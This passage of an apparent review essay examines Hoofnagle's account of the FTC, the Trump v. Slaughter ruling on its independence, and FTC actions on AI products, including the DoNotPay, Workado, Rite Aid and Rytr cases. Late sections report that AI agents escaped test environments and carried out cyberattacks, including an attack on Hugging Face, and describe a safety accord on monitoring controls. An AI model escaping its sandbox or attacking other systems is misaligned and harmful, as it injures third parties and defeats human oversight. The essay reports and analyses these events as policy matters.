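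If a seller promises an 18-karat gold trinket and delivers a 10-karat one, Hoofnagle writes, an economist can measure the injury as the difference in price. A free online service has no price, and usually no more private version to compare it with. Few Safari users had probably read Google's statement about tracking, and many may not have cared, so an economist at the bureau could even think the $22.5 million penalty was too high. Hoofnagle says this reasoning reduces the penalty to zero in most privacy cases.

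Hoofnagle thinks ideology also plays a part. The three economists then responsible for privacy cases had all joined under James Miller, the Reagan-era chairman, or Miller's like-minded successor. He also obtained the bureau's reading list on privacy through a freedom of information request. The first paper listed came from a think tank funded by telecommunications and Silicon Valley companies, and the list omitted well-known work on the harms of losing privacy. The reading list is better evidence of ideology than when the economists joined, because an economist's views can change a good deal in thirty years.

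According to Hoofnagle, the lawyers work around the economists by alleging deception, which requires no weighing of costs and benefits. Nomi, for instance, tracked people through signals from their phones. The FTC charged it with failing to give notices it had promised, although probably hardly anyone cared about them. The agency therefore has another, internal reason to be reluctant to allege unfairness. Alleging deception also lets the FTC win such a case without deciding whether the tracking itself was acceptable.

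Hoofnagle does not want to exclude the economists. He thinks they are right to treat each case as a policy decision, and that lawyers can be rigid and out of touch with markets. He wants better evidence of what privacy is worth, and offers several kinds:

- About 30 percent of Americans paid between $1.25 and $5.50 a month to keep their telephone numbers unlisted.
- One economist estimated that avoiding telemarketing calls was worth between $13 and $98 to each household, or at least $1.42 billion in total.
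- Google charged businesses $5 a month for a service that did not scan their email for advertising, while it scanned the email of people who used the free version.
- In a survey for a lawsuit, 60 percent of drivers said they would refuse a $50 discount on a licence renewal if the state could sell their names and addresses to marketers. The state was selling each record for one cent.

These figures are good evidence that privacy is worth more than zero, but the FTC couldn't simply put any of them in a complaint. As Hoofnagle admits, Google's $5 bought other features too, and drivers might act differently if someone actually offered them $50. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The FTC wouldn't need a precise figure, though, because courts ask it only for a "reasonable approximation" when it seeks money.

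Unlisted numbers and the Do Not Call Registry are some evidence against Tushnet's doubt that consumers would recognise the privacy "seat belt" Hoofnagle hopes for. Both became popular, and people could see what they were getting. But most online tracking is invisible and changes constantly, so her objection still applies to the cases that matter most to him.

Hoofnagle probably blamed the economists too much at first. In *Privacy and Security Through the Lens of the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics* (2016), an earlier version of the chapter, he wrote that the FTC rarely sought money mainly because the economists doubted there was injury and because remedies came too late to matter. By 2018 he had added the lawyers' preference for settlement. Both versions list refunds among the powerful tools the agency was neglecting, but since *AMG Capital*, persuading the economists would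 no longer be enough to get them.

### Politics

Hoofnagle and colleagues say the limit on commissioners from one party helps keep the FTC bipartisan, and note that most of its privacy cases passed 5–0. This bipartisanship was one reason they preferred the FTC to a new privacy agency. They thought the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had stopped being a serious enforcer once a new presidential appointee took charge, whereas the FTC had "thus far weathered the Trump Administration". But the commissioners had already split by party in the Facebook case, where the two dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, were both Democrats.

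In March 2025 President Trump fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats. The FTC Act allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the same protection after President Roosevelt fired another FTC commissioner.

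A district court ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the President keep her out while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a dissent, quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, that the President could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence". On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 for the President and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

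Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who must be able to remove the officials who use it for him. In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that an agency that makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court is plainly executing the law. He added that voters can hold someone responsible only if the President is in charge.

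Roberts also argued that independence from the President often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. Hoofnagle's history gives this some support. Congress blocked the FTC's cigarette label and punished the agency over KidVid, and Hoofnagle and colleagues say that fear of Congress still made it cautious in 2019. But having to satisfy the President as well wouldn't obviously make the agency freer.

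Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, emphasised in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention a general power to remove officials. She argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for ninety years when deciding how much power to give such agencies. She also thought the decision would make the other safeguards easy to evade, since a President can bypass the limit on party seats by firing the other party's commissioners and leaving their places empty. "Just look at the FTC today", she wrote, when the agency had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

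Commentators disagree about how much will change. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn says the White House may influence the FTC's consumer protection priorities more directly, and policy may swing more between administrations. Mark MacCarthy expects little change in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided, But Changes Little* (2026). Sotomayor's dissent partly supports his view, since she points out that Presidents already chose the chair, influenced the budget and saw the agency's priorities shift when they took office.

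The change matters a great deal for Hoofnagle's thesis, however. He called the FTC bipartisan and incrementalist, but a commission without members of an opposing party has nobody inside to dissent, as Slaughter did over Facebook. He also attributed the agency's steadiness to its long-serving staff, whom the ruling does not directly affect. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), warns that the ruling may affect civil servants' job protections too.

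Hoofnagle does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision. In 2019 he and his co-authors asked for "a greater shield from political pressure", and the Court has now removed the main shield the agency had. Congress could still create a weaker one. The Congressional Research Service suggests, for example, that Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners for any action, which would normally give the minority party a say. That would also slow down an already slow agency, and a President could veto the bill.

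Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote a separate opinion urging the Court to go further. He wants it to limit what the President now controls by using other doctrines, including those against vague laws and against handing Congress's power to agencies. Section 5 would be an obvious target. Roberts had already called the idea of unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract", though Hoofnagle admires that openness.

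## What happened when the FTC turned to AI products

Because Section 5 is so open-ended, the FTC could bring cases over AI products without a new law from Congress. Hoofnagle finished his book before these cases, so readers have to infer what he would have thought of them, although his introduction warned about automated decisions that customers can't see. His account fits the cases against false AI advertising very well, but it fits less well when the agency addresses tools that other people misuse and what chatbots should say.

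### Claims about what AI can do

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told people they could sue for assault without a lawyer, and it offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged in a complaint announced in September 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. All five commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, voted for the case.

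DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. *AMG Capital* did not prevent the payment because that decision limits what the FTC can win from a court, and a company can still agree to pay in a settlement.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, which is little better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model worked effectively only on academic writing. The order, which the FTC proposed in April 2025, bars Workado from making claims about accuracy unless it has reliable evidence when it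 makes them. Workado also had to email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance, but it did not have to pay refunds.

In both cases the FTC relied on the rule from *Pfizer* that a seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim, so it did not have to decide how good a robot lawyer should be or explain how either model worked. The cases strongly support Hoofnagle's view that the FTC can apply old advertising law to new technology. The FTC also kept this approach after a change in party control. It had no Democratic commissioners left when it announced the Workado settlement.

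However, AI products are harder to test than mouthwash. A detector may do well on the texts its developer chose and badly on the ones customers submit, and its accuracy can fall whenever a new language model comes out. Workado's order handles this reasonably well by requiring the company to have evidence when it makes each claim. But this requirement has no effect on a developer that avoids specific claims. The FTC can test very little if a company calls its chatbot "helpful" and warns that it makes mistakes.

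### Rite Aid and the harm of a false match

The FTC had already brought an unfairness case against a company that said almost nothing about its AI. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of people, and many of the images were of poor quality. When it found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police.

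In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said Rite Aid had failed to take basic precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy, checking image quality and training employees properly.

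These facts fit the unfairness test well. Customers could hardly avoid a system they didn't know about, and according to the FTC, Rite Aid discouraged employees from telling them about it. Rite Aid could also have taken the precautions and still caught shoplifters.

Much of the injury in Rite Aid's case was embarrassment and harassment, and it is unsettled whether an affront to dignity can make a practice unfair. The FTC did not have to decide that question because there were also tangible consequences. Employees had searched people, thrown them out and stopped them from buying things. A case against a store that silently misidentified people and took no action against them would be much harder.

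Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. Sears also had to destroy its tracking data, but the Rite Aid order goes further by covering algorithms, since a trained model can preserve much of the value of destroyed data. These duties are far easier to check than a promise to run a "reasonable" privacy program. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it agreed to the order and closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order matters mainly as a warning to other retailers.

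### Rytr and the misuse of a tool

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with dozens of functions, including one called "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber could type in a few words and get a detailed product review. The FTC said these reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the subscriber had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if the subscriber published them. Some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, and a few tens of thousands.

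Because Rytr had not published any reviews itself, the FTC relied partly on the theory of means and instrumentalities, under which a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the tools to deceive. The theory goes back at least to *Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a manufacturer that sold underwear labelled as wool when some of it contained only 10 percent wool. The labels misled shoppers, though not the shopkeepers who stocked the underwear. But Winsted's labels were false when they left the factory, whereas a review from Rytr deceived nobody until a subscriber posted it.

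The FTC also alleged that the review function was unfair. The commissioners split 3–2 over the case, with the three Democrats in favour. The final order, issued in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

The main dispute was over injury. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, wrote the dissent, which Melissa Holyoak joined. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* summarises Ferguson's argument that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people cannot avoid. In his view, the FTC could not punish the developer of a multipurpose tool because other people might use it to deceive. He also worried that such cases would discourage innovation, a concern relevant to the last part of the unfairness test, which weighs injury against benefits.

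The majority's legal position was reasonable. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC did not have to identify a shopper whom a fake review had cheated. It is also hard to think of an honest reason to generate tens of thousands of reviews. But the FTC counted the reviews that subscribers generated, and did not show how many they posted or whether anyone relied on them. Ferguson was right that this was thin evidence of injury. The heaviest users were probably better targets, especially since an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 lets the agency seek civil penalties from businesses that buy or sell fake reviews.

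In December 2025, under Ferguson, the Commission set the order aside. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Commission concluded that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision was also consistent with White House instructions to reconsider the previous administration's broader enforcement theories.

The reversal challenges the idea that FTC settlements work like common law. Courts can also overrule their precedents, but they normally have to address the earlier court's reasoning. No court had ruled on Rytr, so a new FTC majority could vote to cancel the order a year later. Other companies can still study consent orders to learn what the FTC expects, but they now also have to consider which commissioners approved them.

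### The proposed statement on accuracy

Ferguson was cautious about AI, except on political bias. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC ninety days to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI and when that ban overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs". The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers.

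The FTC published a draft on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. Under the draft, companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Keith Fentonmiller, a critic of the draft, explains the FTC's theory in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Companies sell their chatbots as helpful, so users expect the most accurate answers the model can give. If a company steers the answers towards another goal without telling users, it has probably deceived them.

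Part of this is ordinary deception law, which covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. If a chatbot recommended products because their makers had secretly paid for it, most users would feel cheated, and the FTC would have a strong case. The FTC objected to Sears's fine print for much the same reason.

The first problem is the word "accuracy". Developers shape a model's answers throughout its training, for example when they teach it to refuse dangerous requests or to be polite, so there is no unsteered chatbot to use as a baseline. On many political questions, people also disagree about which answer is accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The EFF wants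 the FTC to withdraw the draft and return to protecting consumers.

Fentonmiller further objects that the FTC did not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. This point is weaker in law than it sounds, because the FTC only has to show that a claim is likely to mislead. But it is a fair criticism of the method, and awkward for Ferguson, who had objected to Rytr's order because nobody had shown any injury. Fentonmiller also objects that the draft ignores the Supreme Court's free speech decisions, including *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which gave video games full First Amendment protection. Tushnet had found too little First Amendment analysis in Hoofnagle's book, and that gap matters in practice here. The FTC can punish false advertising without much difficulty, but a rule about which answers a chatbot should give on race or politics looks much more like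 a rule about speech.

Even if the theory is right, it may not accomplish what the executive order asked for. If the deception is failing to tell users about the steering, a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling them. The FTC would then have no obvious conflict to justify overriding the state law. Users would get another notice that they would probably ignore, so Hoofnagle's complaints about notice and choice would still apply.

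The draft is also hard to reconcile with his description of an incrementalist agency. The FTC has set out its powers in policy statements before, but its 1983 letter on deception drew on decades of decided cases, while in 2026 it announced its theory before it had such cases to draw on. Fentonmiller compares the draft to KidVid, which *The Washington Post* mocked at the time as an attempt to become a "national nanny". The comparison is partly unfair because KidVid was a proposed rule, and a policy statement does not bind companies in the same way. A company could still decide that it is safer to change its chatbot than to test the FTC's theory in court. The comment period closed at the end of July, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted the statement.

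### The investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In the best-known incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

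It isn't clear when the investigation began. The FTC's spokesperson said it opened in the summer. But Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, reports that an FTC official told the *New York Post* both that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago" and that he had started it before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. These statements are hard to reconcile. Depending on the date, the FTC was either examining the industry before the scandal, which is how Hoofnagle says its staff usually work, or responding to the news.

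The role of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is also uncertain. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as a subject of the investigation, while CBS News reported that the FTC planned to request information from it. The FTC may only want evidence from METR, which had published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August.

The FTC sent civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The details come from one unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The source said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards,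 marketing and privacy policies, and that demands to outside AI organisations would follow. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

The latest confirmed step came on 26 October. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent demands to individuals at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

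None of this is an accusation, and the FTC has not said which legal theory it might use. The reported request for marketing materials suggests that it is looking for deception, such as a claim about safety that the company's records contradict. Unfairness would be harder to prove. In the BJ's case, thieves used shoppers' card details, so the injury to consumers was plain. In the Hugging Face attack, the immediate victim was another company, so the FTC would have to show that the attack injured consumers or was likely to.

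Ferguson has at least rejected one possible defence, saying at a Reuters event in September that companies were describing AI agents as if they were people to avoid liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan treats this as part of a wider shift in the administration's message on AI, but it is compatible with the Rytr dissent, because Rytr's subscribers were the ones who might have deceived people, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents. Zweifel-Keegan also thinks that Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" creates a federal standard in practice, so companies will need detailed logs of what their agents did and who authorised it. Keeping such logs is sensible, but calling this a standard seems premature, because a remark at an event is much weaker guidance than even a consent order.

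The investigation also shows what the FTC's loss of independence means in practice. Ferguson co-chairs the President's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix such incidents immediately. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC sent its demands for testimony on the day the company was pitching them its stock market listing. This doesn't prove the FTC singled Anthropic out, because the company had reported serious incidents and any competent consumer protection agency might have wanted its executives' testimony. But before *Trump v. Slaughter*, commissioners from the other party could have looked at the file and objected if they saw a political motive.

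Some states have moved faster than the FTC. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Promises made at the White House

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

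- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

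Parts of the accord could still become legally binding, in the same way that the FTC enforces industry codes. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce the commitments if the companies fail to keep them. But a company would first have to tell the public that it follows the accord, and signing it may not be enough, because the accord describes what companies "should" do. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company advertised, for instance, that independent auditors check its models.

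How much the FTC could enforce would vary from layer to layer. Anyone can check whether a board has the promised committee. It is harder to judge whether internal controls are good enough, and that kind of question made Hoofnagle doubt the Google order and led the appeals court to throw out the LabMD order. If the outside auditors mostly evaluate what managers tell them, their audits could have the same weakness he found in the FTC's own privacy assessments. A company that broke its promise would generally face an order before a fine. Facebook has already been through that process under Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta.

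Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, has cited the history of online privacy to warn against trusting AI companies to regulate themselves. That history supports his warning. In the late 1990s the FTC gave websites time to adopt their own privacy standards. When it surveyed a random sample of busy sites in 2000, only 20 percent even partly followed the four basic practices it looked for, covering notice, choice, access and security. A majority of commissioners asked Congress for a law. The following year Muris took over as chairman and chose to rely on enforcement instead.

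Levine's warning is consistent with Hoofnagle's point that voluntary codes can trap the companies that adopt them. The FTC did catch companies breaking their privacy promises, often usefully, but only afterwards and one at a time, while the rest of the industry built its business on personal data. The same delay would matter more with a model that can break into other people's systems. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Congress received similar advice about online privacy in 2000 and still has not passed a general privacy law.
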